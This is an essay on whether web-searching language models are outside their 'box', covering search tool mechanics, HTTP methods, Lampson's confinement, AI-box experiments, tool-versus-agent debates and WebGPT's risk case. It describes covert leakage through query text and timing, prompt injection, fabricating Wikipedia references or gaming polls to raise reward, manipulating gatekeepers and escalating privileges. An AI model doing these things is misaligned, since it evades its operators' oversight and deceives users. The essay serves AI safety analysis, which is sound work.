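# Whether an AI connected to a search engine is already acting outside its box

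## How a model searches the web, and three meanings of "out of the box"

In AI safety, a box is any arrangement meant to limit what an AI system can affect or learn outside itself. Writers proposed boxes long before any system seemed to need one, usually without an internet connection. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, take in text and produce text. From 2021, developers connected them to search engines, then to live web pages, and later to tools that send email and spend money. People have argued ever since about whether a model that can search the web has already left its box.

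The question is confusing partly because "searching the web" covers several technical arrangements, some of which never contact a website. The word "box" also combines several questions that can have different answers.

### One question, step by step

A traveller tells a chatbot that she has a ticket for flight XY482 from London to Lisbon (an invented flight), and later asks, "is my flight late?" Her messages go to the provider, the company that runs the model, which can keep a record of them. The model's training doesn't cover this morning's delays, so it needs to look them up.

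The model has no network connection. It produces text, and if someone has switched on a search tool, some of that text can be a request in a fixed format, which the provider's software reads and carries out. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, lists three such requests: run a search, open a page, and find something within a page. By default the model chooses whether to make a request, but it cannot turn the search tool on. A user can't turn it on just by asking for a search either, according to OpenAI's instructions for building agents (models that run in a loop, making a series of tool calls towards a goal).

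The model now writes a query, perhaps "XY482 flight status today", and the software sends it to a search index, a stored record of web pages kept by the provider or an outside search company. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT sometimes sends its rewritten queries to outside search companies, along with a rough location inferred from the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It doesn't send the IP address itself or the user's account details. For business and university customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* lists Microsoft's Bing as a recipient, and some requests go to specialist suppliers of weather, sports or financial data. These companies receive the request from OpenAI, not the traveller, but they can still log it.

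A search query can reveal private information even after the user's name is removed. Microsoft, whose Copilot assistant can draw on a firm's emails and documents, publishes examples of what Copilot sends to Bing. In one, an employee whose firm is considering buying a company called Fabrikam asks for a financial summary, and Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". In another, an employee asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product, and the query contains the colleague's name and the subject of the decision, although the public web has no information about it. In a third, Copilot reads an internal strategy document, identifies clean energy policy as its theme and includes those words in the query, but doesn't send the document itself. Administrators can audit the exact wording of all such queries, so the customer can at least find out afterwards what was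 sent.

The software adds the results, which are titles, excerpts and addresses, to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words. This step sends nothing out, but it can affect what the model sends next. A web page may contain text that the model mistakes for instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Ordinary results also affect later searches. In an example from OpenAI, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT first searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reading the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never typed "CHS-114", which presumably came from the first results. An earlier edition of OpenAI's developer guide contrasts a quick lookup, which passes the user's question to the search tool, with longer investigations, in which the model repeatedly decides whether to search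 again and may consult hundreds of sources. As an investigation continues, a smaller share of the outgoing text comes from the user.

If the excerpts do not answer the question, the model may open the airline's status page. In a live fetch, the provider's machine requests the page from the airline's own server. The server receives the web address, which may well end in "flight=XY482", along with the time and the machine's network address, and probably logs all of this. If the provider instead reads a cached page, a copy it stored earlier, the airline receives nothing.

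Finally, the model tells the traveller that her flight is forty minutes late, and she leaves home later than she had planned. An answer can also reveal information about the user to another website. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* describes a user who asks where to buy a car nearby and gets a link whose address ends in "London". Clicking the link tells the car site where the user lives. The user's browser sends that request to an address the model wrote.

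### Degrees of access

Providers differ in how much of this they permit, and one provider may offer several settings. With no tools, a model can explain how airlines report delays but can't find out whether flight XY482 is delayed. Only its answer leaves the system. A model with access to a fixed collection of documents, such as saved timetables, can look up when XY482 is scheduled to land, and its queries go to a database that the operator controls.

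A search index with cached pages covers far more of the web, still without contacting the websites. OpenAI calls this offline search, and its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that when browsing uses only cached content, no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that pages may be missing or stale, that no particular page has a guaranteed refresh time, and that results may not show when the provider stored them. This makes offline search close to useless for checking a flight's status, since the model could report yesterday's delay as today's. A cached page also keeps any malicious instructions that were in the original.

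Live fetches get the current version of a page by contacting the website's server. They are the default in OpenAI's search tool for developers, who can turn them off or restrict searches to up to 100 approved domains. *Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes an intermediate setting, added in June 2026 to the command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In this mode, the agent sends live search queries but can open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's servers have approved.

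Code with network access can do more than a search tool. An agent like Codex writes programs and runs them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and OpenAI controls those programs' network access separately from search. By default, the programs have no network access, while search runs from the cache. The separation matters because limits on a search tool don't apply to a program. A script with an open connection can contact any address, send any type of request and repeat it every minute.

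A model can also have write access, which is permission to change things outside, such as by submitting forms, sending email or making purchases. A model with write access to the traveller's accounts could move her to a later flight and warn her hotel. Search and write access can overlap. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT search also covers restaurant reservations through OpenTable, Resy and Yelp. The user confirms the booking, and ChatGPT can fill in a name and email address if the user agrees.

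A higher one of these degrees does not always include the lower ones. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting, for people with sensitive data, that limits ChatGPT's browsing to cached pages. In company-managed workspaces, however, the setting does not automatically disable every connected app, and administrators may leave some write actions on. A model there might be able to edit a company record but unable to load an airline's status page. OpenAI advises those administrators that reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to it, because writing creates side effects that an attacker might be able to see.

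### GET, HEAD, POST and the meaning of "safe"

People who think web search is harmless often point to the type of request it uses. Browsers and fetching tools exchange messages with web servers under a set of rules called HTTP. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), also known as RFC 9110, is the current standard for what those messages mean. Each request begins with a method, a word that indicates its purpose. A GET request retrieves the current content at an address. A HEAD request retrieves the same reply without the content, which is useful for checking that a link works. A POST request sends data for the server to process, such as form entries or a message for a bulletin board.

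Fielding and colleagues call a method safe when its meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the client, here the software that sends the request, neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET and HEAD are safe, and POST is not. The definition covers only what the client asks for, and they acknowledge that a safe request can still have side effects. Most servers add a line to a log after every request, and a log can grow until it fills the disk and crashes the server. A GET request that follows an advertisement often charges the advertiser. Some editing software puts commands in its web addresses, with endings like "page?do=delete", so that fetching the address deletes something.

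In the last case, the standard requires the site's owner to disable such an action when a safe request triggers it. The client did not ask for the deletion and is not accountable for it. This is a sensible way to assign blame, and it lets search engines crawl the web without checking every link first. But some owners are careless, so a model's safe requests can still change or delete things. People already disagreed about how much weight to give this risk when OpenAI built its first browsing model in 2021.

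The distinction is imprecise in the other direction too. Many POST requests change nothing of consequence, and the standard suggests using POST for sensitive search terms, to keep them out of the web address. A filter that lets a model send GET requests but blocks POST requests will therefore block some harmless lookups and allow an occasional deletion. The filter is still useful. Fielding and colleagues recommend that software distinguish safe from unsafe methods so that it can warn the user before an unsafe action. They add that the distinction helps software limit automated actions when it handles content it cannot trust. Much of the content a model handles when it searches the web is of this kind.

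The term "safe" does not cover disclosure. A GET request carries its search terms in the address, and they leak from there into access logs, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026). In *The HTTP QUERY Method*, Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) define a new request that is safe in the standard's sense but carries its query in the body, as a POST request does, where long and complicated queries fit more easily. An operator who lets a model send "only safe requests" now also lets it attach a body of text to each one, if the rule is read literally.

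### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks whether a searching model is out of its box may be asking whether the model can send out information it chooses. Any route for doing so is an outgoing channel, and a search query is one. The traveller's query needs only a few characters, but the query box accepts more, so the model could also include her passport number if it were in its context.

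We can also ask whether what gets out has side effects, meaning changes in the outside world beyond giving the user information. A charge to an advertiser counts, but the traveller's late departure from home does not. Even a bare query might have side effects, since a search engine can learn from what people look for. Microsoft promises that Copilot's queries do not affect Bing's rankings, trending topics or automatic suggestions, a promise that would be pointless if no query could affect them.

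Or the person may be asking whether the system went beyond what its operators allowed. The system has escaped in this sense if it reached something outside that they meant to keep it from reaching. Knowing what it can technically reach isn't enough to answer this question, because the answer also depends on what the operators intended. Four versions of the flight example each give a different pattern of answers.

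| What the model does | Does its choice get out? | Does anything change? | Did it exceed its permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a cached timetable from the provider's own index | Only to the provider, and to the traveller in the answer | No, apart from the provider's logs | No |
| Sends a GET request to the airline's status page, as its settings allow | Yes, the flight number reaches the airline | A line in the airline's log | No |
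| Moves the traveller to a later flight at her request | Yes | Yes, she has a different seat on a different plane | No |
| Has permission for cached search only, finds a gap in its sandbox and fetches the live status page | Yes | A line in the airline's log | Yes |

The rebooking changes the most but breaks no rule. The fetch through the gap is an escape, although it is indistinguishable at the airline's server from the permitted GET request two rows above. People who worry about stolen data will find even the permitted fetch alarming because of its answer in the first column, while people who worry about a system that defies its operators will be unconcerned by that fetch but very concerned about the last row.

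Some cases are hard to place in the table. Suppose the traveller pastes in a link to her booking, and on the airline's badly built site, fetching a neighbouring link cancels the ticket. The model, which has permission to send GET requests, follows that link while looking for the departure time. Its choice has now left the box and cancelled her ticket. Whether it exceeded its permission depends on whether the operators meant to allow a type of request or only a type of result, and they may never have considered the difference.

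## Confinement, oracles and tool AI before models could search, 1973 to 2020

The first box was designed for ordinary programs, not AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) worried about a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, as people now do with tax calculators. The protections of the day could keep the program away from any file the customer hadn't shared, but they couldn't stop it from passing the shared data to the program's owner. Such a leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no sign. Lampson wanted to confine the program so that it could send information only to the program that called it.

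Lampson wanted to protect a customer's data from a program's owner. Later writers on AI borrowed his idea of confinement to protect the world from the program itself.

### Lampson's leaks and rules

The program can leak data in obvious ways, such as keeping the data until its owner next calls it, writing the data to a file, or sending a message. Less obviously, it can encode data in the bill for its services, since its owner has to get a copy. If the system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it, the program can open and close files in a pattern that its owner can detect by trying to write to them. It can also alternate between heavy and light work, so that the machine slows down in a rhythm that another program can time.

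Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because the program is supposed to use it. He called changes in the machine's speed a covert channel because nobody designed them for communication. Files and memory are storage channels. A covert channel may be very slow, but as long as the program affects the machine's speed at all, a suitable code will get the message through the noise.

Forbidding a program to keep memory between calls or to call any other program is enough to prevent all this. Lampson thought this rule quite impractical, since even asking the operating system for a file is a call, so he relaxed it. A confined program may call another program if the customer trusts that program not to leak the data or help anyone else leak it. Any program the customer doesn't trust must be confined too. The customer decides what the confined program can put into the bill and the covert channels,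 and the operating system enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. A customer who finds this too expensive can instead limit how much leaks.

By this standard, a model that sends queries to an outside search company is calling another program, and a public search engine doesn't run under confinement. The model therefore counts as confined only if the customer trusts the search company. Microsoft's promises about what happens to Copilot's queries may be good, but a customer who relies on them is trusting a supplier instead of a technical barrier.

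In Lampson's fix for the file-locking leak, when someone wants to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the system gives the program a copy, so the writer never learns that anyone was reading. Similarly, when a model reads a cached web page, the website's owner doesn't learn that the page was read. To hide the choice of page from the provider too, the operator would have to put the copy of the web on the same isolated machine as the model.

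### How much a query can carry

Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could leak "a few bits or tens of bits", where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A program that picks freely from a list of N messages known to the receiver can convey at most log₂ N bits by its choice.

If a model may send only one of eight fixed queries, such as "weather in Lisbon" or "hotels in Lisbon", each query carries up to 3 bits, because 8 is 2³. If the model can instead write its own 50-character query using an alphabet of 64 symbols, each character carries up to 6 bits, because 64 is 2⁶, and the whole query carries up to 50 × 6 = 300 bits. One such query can carry as much information as 100 fixed queries.

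A nine-digit passport number needs just under 30 bits, so it takes up a tenth of the free query. The menu can also carry it in ten queries, if whoever sees them knows the code. An operator who restricts what a model can search for should therefore also restrict how often it can search. These figures are upper limits, because a query that has to pass for an honest search can't use most of the possible strings, but they leave out any information the model could send through the timing of its queries. Even one bit can do damage if it reveals whether a company has decided to buy its rival.

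### The AI-box experiments

Lampson deliberately left one route open by letting a confined program tell its caller anything. A tax calculator, for example, has to report its result to be useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), a writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought this freedom would be fatal with a machine much cleverer than its caller. People kept telling him that they would refuse to let such a machine out, so he offered to play the part of the machine while they tried to keep it confined.

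In Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper with sole authority to release it. They type to each other privately for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must really decide to release the AI, so tricking them into typing "you are out" doesn't count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character, but has to keep talking. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and within the game the cure is real. Afterwards, the players reveal only the outcome.

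Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if he failed, but both let him out. Yudkowsky told a mailing list at the time that the second game took about four hours. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, with the AI player winning many but not all of them. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a later player known as Tuxedage called winning "ridiculously easy", but also found Yudkowsky's rules lacking and wrote new ones.

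This is weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called it "strictly anecdotal". Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the arguments would work on a different gatekeeper, or whether they worked because releasing an imaginary AI has no real consequences. The games also aren't comparable, because Yudkowsky's opponents came to him, while Corwin approached his own and set no time limit. On the mailing list, Michael Wiik objected that an AI player who is free to lie could lie about keeping to the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and has to announce the release personally. That protects against one kind of cheating but doesn't make the result general. The games do count against the claim that no conversation could ever persuade a committed gatekeeper, but they can't be used to estimate how often persuasion would succeed.

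For the dispute about search, the most interesting part of Yudkowsky's page is an aside in the rules. He says that the AI player hasn't won just because the gatekeeper grants something that a real AI "could obviously use to get loose". His two examples are a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device and "input-only" access to an internet connection that can send arbitrary GET requests. He puts "input-only" in quotation marks, fairly, because the AI could send information out in the web addresses it requests. But he doesn't explain how the AI would escape. It would need a server on which a GET request does something useful to it, or an accomplice who reads the logs, and whether it could find either depends on how capable it is. A stored copy of the web offers neither, so this example gives no reason to fear giving an AI a stored copy.

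### Leakproof worlds and oracles

*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes his proposal that AI should evolve inside simulated worlds from which nothing could leak, as the safest route to machines more intelligent than people. Chalmers was much less hopeful in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that a simulated world is useful or interesting only if its makers can observe it, and that whatever they observe has already leaked out. The makers will also have some way to give the AI more access, for example to the internet. He thought many of the benefits of such an AI may lie in this kind of access, so its makers will be tempted to grant it from the start.

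Chalmers concluded that information must not leak into the box either. A superintelligence with access to human texts could model our psychology and behave in ways that would lead its observers to release it, even if it never spoke to them directly. On this view, a read-only copy of the web is among the worst things to put in the box, although it lets nothing out. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human text before anyone connects them to a search engine, so they don't meet his condition even with every connection switched off.

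His argument concerns a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He says such a system will leave if it wants to, and the only experiments he cites are Yudkowsky's. He thinks confinement is more promising for early systems, which people could study for a while before allowing limited communication and later wider access.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), define oracle AI as AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The definition treats an answer as an action. An oracle could consult a stored library of web pages under this definition, because doing so affects nobody, but a query to someone else's server is an extra action that isn't an answer. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that people could fall into traps, give in to manipulation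 or come to depend on the oracle. It still rates oracles as strictly safer than unrestricted AI. That seems right, since an unrestricted AI can also talk to people and can do other things too.

One response is to make the answers smaller. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) applied Lampson's problem to Chalmers's and proposed a protocol of "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI, but more slowly. Suppose a scientist has two equally promising cancer treatments that would each take three years to develop and test. The AI says which to try first. Its answer is one bit, and if it deliberately picks the wrong treatment, the scientist is no worse off than after an unlucky coin toss.

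The example works, but it is hard to think of many valuable questions like it, and three hundred answers carry as much information as one freely worded 50-character query. In his later essay *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy also warned of channels that no protocol mentions. For example, an AI could send Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He thought permanent confinement was unlikely but hoped confinement would give researchers some time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also considered cutting off communication networks an obvious precaution, but he saw such restrictions as at best a supplement to giving the AI the right goals.

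*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) went further and argued from the theory of computation that total containment is impossible in principle, because strict containment would require simulating the AI's program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. But Lampson's rules don't require predicting what a program will do, because they block its channels whatever it does. A machine with no connections and no users is therefore safe without any simulation.

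It is also useless, according to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an essay on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay imagines an AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice. If she builds the technology it describes without fully understanding it, she has become its arms and legs, even if it never manipulated her. The essay concludes that an AI stops being safe as soon as people let it affect the world enough to be useful. This is persuasive for inventions that nobody can check, but it is too strong as a general claim, because choosing between two cancer treatments is useful and carries very little risk.

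### The dispute over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought discussions of boxing an AI assumed the wrong kind of machine. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a review of Yudkowsky's organisation as a possible recipient of donations, he used Google Maps as his model of a safer AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. It isn't designed to pursue the goal of getting the driver anywhere, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

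Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both calculate from an existing data set which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. He saw no need to trap a tool, since it wouldn't want anything. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation, which he believed was possible in nearly all modern software.

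Some people had objected to Karnofsky that a tool needs data, and that collecting data is already a way of acting. He replied that the tool takes its data, D, as fixed and can recommend that people collect more. He added that it might also have a few safe, predetermined ways of getting more data itself, "such as using Google's API" (Google's interface for other programs), and that over time people could stop reviewing the kinds of data collection that had proved reliable. So his tool could already search the web, though he mentioned this only in passing. He doesn't say whether it would choose from preset queries or write its own, and he had no particular reason to care, because a system without goals has no motive to smuggle information out. The difference would have mattered to Lampson, whose customer has to worry about a program whatever its motives.

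Yudkowsky's answer, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), argued that "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. No planner can examine every possible action, so what it suggests depends partly on which plans its search method finds easily. The AI must also summarize its plans for people, who may have no way to check a claim such as that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. If the designers tell it to prefer plans that users understand, they have told it to choose its words by their effect on users. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies, with great confidence, that the patient will soon die of it, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

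The example depends on a system that predicts how its user will react and picks its answer accordingly. A route planner like Google Maps, which ranks journeys by time and displays the list, doesn't do this, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The objection does apply to systems whose designers select answers for their effect on people. OpenAI trained WebGPT, the browsing model it built in 2021, partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, which rewards answers that people like. That is far from planning a suicide, but it is more than displaying scores. Yudkowsky also admitted that he hadn't worked out precisely what people gain by having a human approve each of an AI's suggestions.

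Karnofsky's second premise was that tools would remain tools. In an exchange with him, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of Yudkowsky's organisation, pointed out how easily a tool could become part of an agent (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He imagined a trivial "master" program that keeps asking an oracle which packets of data to send to the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. The oracle still only answers questions, but the two programs together are an agent. Karnofsky granted that such an oracle would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain power. He also observed that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the car to it, "something that is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

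Letting a language model act turned out to be both easy and tempting. It takes only a short program that carries out the requests the model writes. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculation from execution, but this also makes execution easy to add. As for temptation, Yudkowsky had already replied that a lot of software acts without asking, from cars that adjust their own fuel mixture to programs that trade shares in microseconds, and that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in better maps.

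The essayist Gwern Branwen turned this observation into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The economic part is that having a person read and approve every suggestion is slow and expensive, so firms that let their software act will tend to beat firms that don't. The technical part is that a system that can choose what to look at next, or which calculation to run, will learn more than one that has to work with whatever it is given, so agents would be better than tools even at answering questions.

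The economic argument depends on supervision costing more than the mistakes it prevents. This is true of fuel mixtures, where nobody could approve each adjustment in time. It is much less true of bank transfers, where a mistake is expensive and confirming takes a second. So one would expect tools to become agents more in some tasks than in others, as search tools later did. ChatGPT, for example, chooses its own searches but asks the user to confirm a restaurant booking.

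The technical argument looks stronger, because no fixed data set contains this morning's flight delays. But the agent in that argument is a system that chooses its own next step, while Yudkowsky feared one that pursues a goal in the world beyond giving an answer. A model that chooses and runs ten searches, reports what it found and stops is an agent in Branwen's sense, but is still fairly close to Karnofsky's tool. It has also sent up to 3,000 bits of its own choosing to a search company.

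## WebGPT and the first dispute over web access, 2021 to 2022

In July 2021, Facebook released BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that wrote its own search queries. Five months later, OpenAI announced WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that could also click on links. It was WebGPT that started the dispute over whether an AI with web access is already acting outside its box. In August 2022, one participant in the dispute mentioned having learned only that day that Facebook's system came first.

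### What BlenderBot 2 sent out

Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) presents the chatbot as the first that could both search the internet and build a long-term memory. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, describe the search method, which uses two separately trained models. The first generates a search query from the conversation, and the second generates the reply from the conversation and the documents the search found (five in the experiments). For training data, the researchers paired up paid workers for about 9,600 conversations and let one worker in each pair search the web, which those workers did on 85% of their turns.

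BlenderBot 2 couldn't open a link, or read the results and try a better query before replying. But it was more than a model with search results added to its input, because it also wrote the queries. In the experiments, the software sent each query, in whatever words the first model had chosen, to Microsoft's Bing, which returned a list of web addresses. The software then looked up the text of those pages in a stored copy of the web, so the websites themselves received nothing.

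BlenderBot 2.0 also stored what it learned in a conversation and used it in later sessions, according to its page on ParlAI, Facebook's platform for dialogue research. WebGPT had much more freedom on the web but no memory of this kind.

### How WebGPT browsed

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave a language model control of a browser. The software showed the model plain text with the question, part of the current web page and a few other details. The model replied with one command from a fixed list. It could search Bing, follow a numbered link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage as a reference, or stop. The software carried out the command and showed the model a new text, which was its only record of earlier steps. The software ignored anything that wasn't a command but still counted it towards a limit of 100 actions. When the browsing ended, the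 model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so people used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. People then compared pairs of the model's answers about 21,500 times. OpenAI used most of these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. If one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is about 73% for a one-point lead.

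OpenAI tried two ways of using the scores. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The other, simpler method leaves the model unchanged, has it answer the same question up to 64 times, and keeps the highest-scoring answer. People preferred the simpler method's answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little, so the best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning. It did browse a great deal, with up to 100 actions in each of 64 attempts, or up to 6,400 actions for one answer.

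People preferred the answers from this version of WebGPT to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Some of its sources were very unreliable. For example, when asked whether a wish made in a dream will come true, it answered that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

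### OpenAI's case that the risk was very low

OpenAI gave WebGPT live access to the web both during training and when it answered test questions. Nakano and colleagues warned that if the model could fill in forms on web pages, it could edit a Wikipedia article to support its answer, then quote the article as a reliable-looking reference. The model could learn to do this even if no human demonstrator had done it. If it happened to try this during reinforcement learning, the high score would probably make it do the same again.

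None of this requires any intent to deceive. If a fabricated reference raised an answer's score by one point, the reward model would predict that people would prefer that answer 73% of the time, since it has no information about who wrote the Wikipedia article. A milder version of the problem had already appeared. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their training encouraged the model to pick references that people would find convincing, even when these didn't fairly reflect the evidence.

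Their example concerns reinforcement learning, but the simpler method has a related problem. If the model tries the Wikipedia trick in 1% of its attempts, the chance that it does so at least once in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. The user reads only the selected answer, but discarding the other 63 does not undo any edits the model made while producing them.

Nakano and colleagues nevertheless judged the risk from WebGPT's side effects to be "very low". The model could affect the outside world only by sending queries to Bing and following existing links. It couldn't edit Wikipedia directly because its browser didn't let it fill in forms. Its access was more restricted than Yudkowsky's "input-only" connection, which let the AI write its own web addresses. WebGPT could only choose from links other people had written, so a click on a page with 64 links conveyed at most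 6 bits of information. Its search queries had no such limit, but they went to only one company.

The WebGPT paper accepted that a capable enough system could "escalate these privileges", using small permissions to gain larger ones, and cited *Crystal Society*, a science-fiction novel by Max Harms. It judged that WebGPT fell far short of such abilities, which seems plainly right given that the model had answered as if wishing works. But much more capable models might pose much more serious risks, so the paper proposed that the more capable a model is, the heavier the burden of proving it safe should be before developers give it web access, even for training.

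The WebGPT paper suggested tripwire tests as one measure to catch a model exploiting its access early, but it didn't describe any. An operator might, for example, give the model a fake encyclopedia with an edit link, and stop the training if the model uses the link to create evidence.

The burden of proof is a sensible idea, but it doesn't commit anyone to much because Nakano and colleagues didn't say how capable a model has to be before developers must provide more evidence, who should assess that evidence, or what should happen if a model fails a test.

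In its public announcement, OpenAI gave a slightly different justification. It acknowledged that following links "can have side-effects" and that web access during training created new risks, but judged the model nowhere near capable enough to exploit those effects dangerously. It was also working on internal safeguards because it expected the risks to grow. The paper relied mainly on the browser's restrictions, such as the one on forms, which can remain in place for a later model. The announcement relied mainly on the model's limited abilities, an argument OpenAI would have to make again each time the model improved.

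### What a click can change

Soon after the announcement, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, asked whether OpenAI had let GPT out of the box. The user thought that letting GPT-3 interact with the open internet met the common standard for being out.

One commenter answered yes, explaining that "following" a link meant sending only GET or HEAD requests, but that even these change things on many websites. Browsers used to load links in advance to save time, but cut back after too many users found that this had logged them out, deleted files or banned people.

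Programmers had known for years that loading a web page could have side effects. An early version of the web's standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.1.1 Safe Methods*, warns about them and adds that some sites "consider that a feature". A well-known case followed in 2005, when Google released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded linked pages before the user asked for them. The web developer Simon Willison (2005) reported in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that people noticed it did this inside password-protected sites too. That could amount to clicking every "delete this" link without triggering the usual confirmation warning.

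Willison at first blamed Google. Under the standard at the time, GET requests "should not" do anything except retrieve, and in web standards "should not" allows exceptions. He thought a link that did more than retrieve was acceptable behind a password. He changed his mind after readers pointed out that a malicious page could make a logged-in user's browser send the same request.

But Web Accelerator could do this damage because it acted while logged in to its users' accounts. WebGPT couldn't fill in forms, so it couldn't log in to anything. The links it could reach were mostly public. Search engines' crawlers follow such links all the time, so one that deletes something doesn't usually last long. The reply was right that WebGPT's clicks weren't guaranteed to be read-only, but it didn't show that they were dangerous.

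A harmless-looking click that improves the model's score is more worrying. A badly built opinion poll, for example, might count a vote each time someone opens the link marked "yes". A model that has to report what most readers think could open the link fifty times and then quote the result. This would be a small-scale version of the Wikipedia trick, and WebGPT's rules would allow it, since it would need no form or password and every request would be a GET.

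Others on the forum didn't think the question mattered much. One argued that OpenAI hadn't released an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do anything a person can, because it didn't have one. This led to a digression about whether GPT-3 was "general". Another user concluded that the organisations likely to build AGI don't use boxes, and someone replied sarcastically that true AI boxing had never been tried. Both users' points may have been fair about WebGPT, but whether a system is in a box doesn't depend on how capable it is. GPT-3 had nothing dangerous to send, which is a reason to worry less, but it could still send text it had composed to an outside company.

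### Hilton's argument and his bright line

Jacob Hilton, one of the four researchers who led the WebGPT project, replied to the worry about unboxing the following month in an essay, *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022). He proposed that researchers practise for controlling advanced AI by making language models reliably truthful. He took seriously the concern that such work might let AI "out of the box" by encouraging research in which models act on the outside world, but he thought the case for that concern was weak.

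Hilton's main reason was that a more capable AI needs less access to cause harm, so a mild restriction would not stop a very capable system. Developers would have to restrict access heavily to get a meaningful benefit, and he thought the damage to research was hard to justify.

Three imaginary models make Hilton's argument easier to assess. The weakest can't do serious harm even with full web access, so restricting that access gains nothing. The strongest can do serious harm even from an isolated sandbox, so restricting its web access gains almost nothing. The one in between is dangerous with web access but harmless without it, so developers need to keep it in a box. Hilton's argument works only if developers will spend little time with models like this one.

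He himself raised the possibility of a period when AI could cause serious damage but couldn't yet escape from sandboxes, and when the precedents set by WebGPT would make things worse. He wrote that he didn't currently find this persuasive but would be interested to hear a better version. He didn't estimate how long such a period might last.

Hilton also thought that giving weak models web access would reveal problems "while the stakes are still low" and give organisations practice in assessing risks before an experiment and monitoring it afterwards. If access turned out to be more dangerous than he thought, researchers could pursue truthfulness in ways that involved less interaction with the outside world.

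He did propose one clear limit, which was that researchers should think carefully before training models on tasks that "actually require real-world side effects". He hoped to see an assistant within a few years that would handle any reasonable task that could be done through text without changing anything in the outside world. For example, it would find out whether a flight is late but wouldn't move the passenger to another one.

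This line has an advantage over a rule about GET requests because it depends on what the user wants done, not on the type of request the software sends. But it doesn't cover side effects that are useful to a model without being necessary for the task. Answering a question never requires anyone to edit Wikipedia, so WebGPT's task was on the permitted side, yet Hilton and his co-authors had explained how training on that task could reward editing Wikipedia. The lack of forms in the browser ruled out the editing, so the bright line still needs a technical restriction to go with it. Hilton also asked researchers only to think before crossing the line, and didn't say that they should never cross it.

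### Habryka's objection to training on the live web

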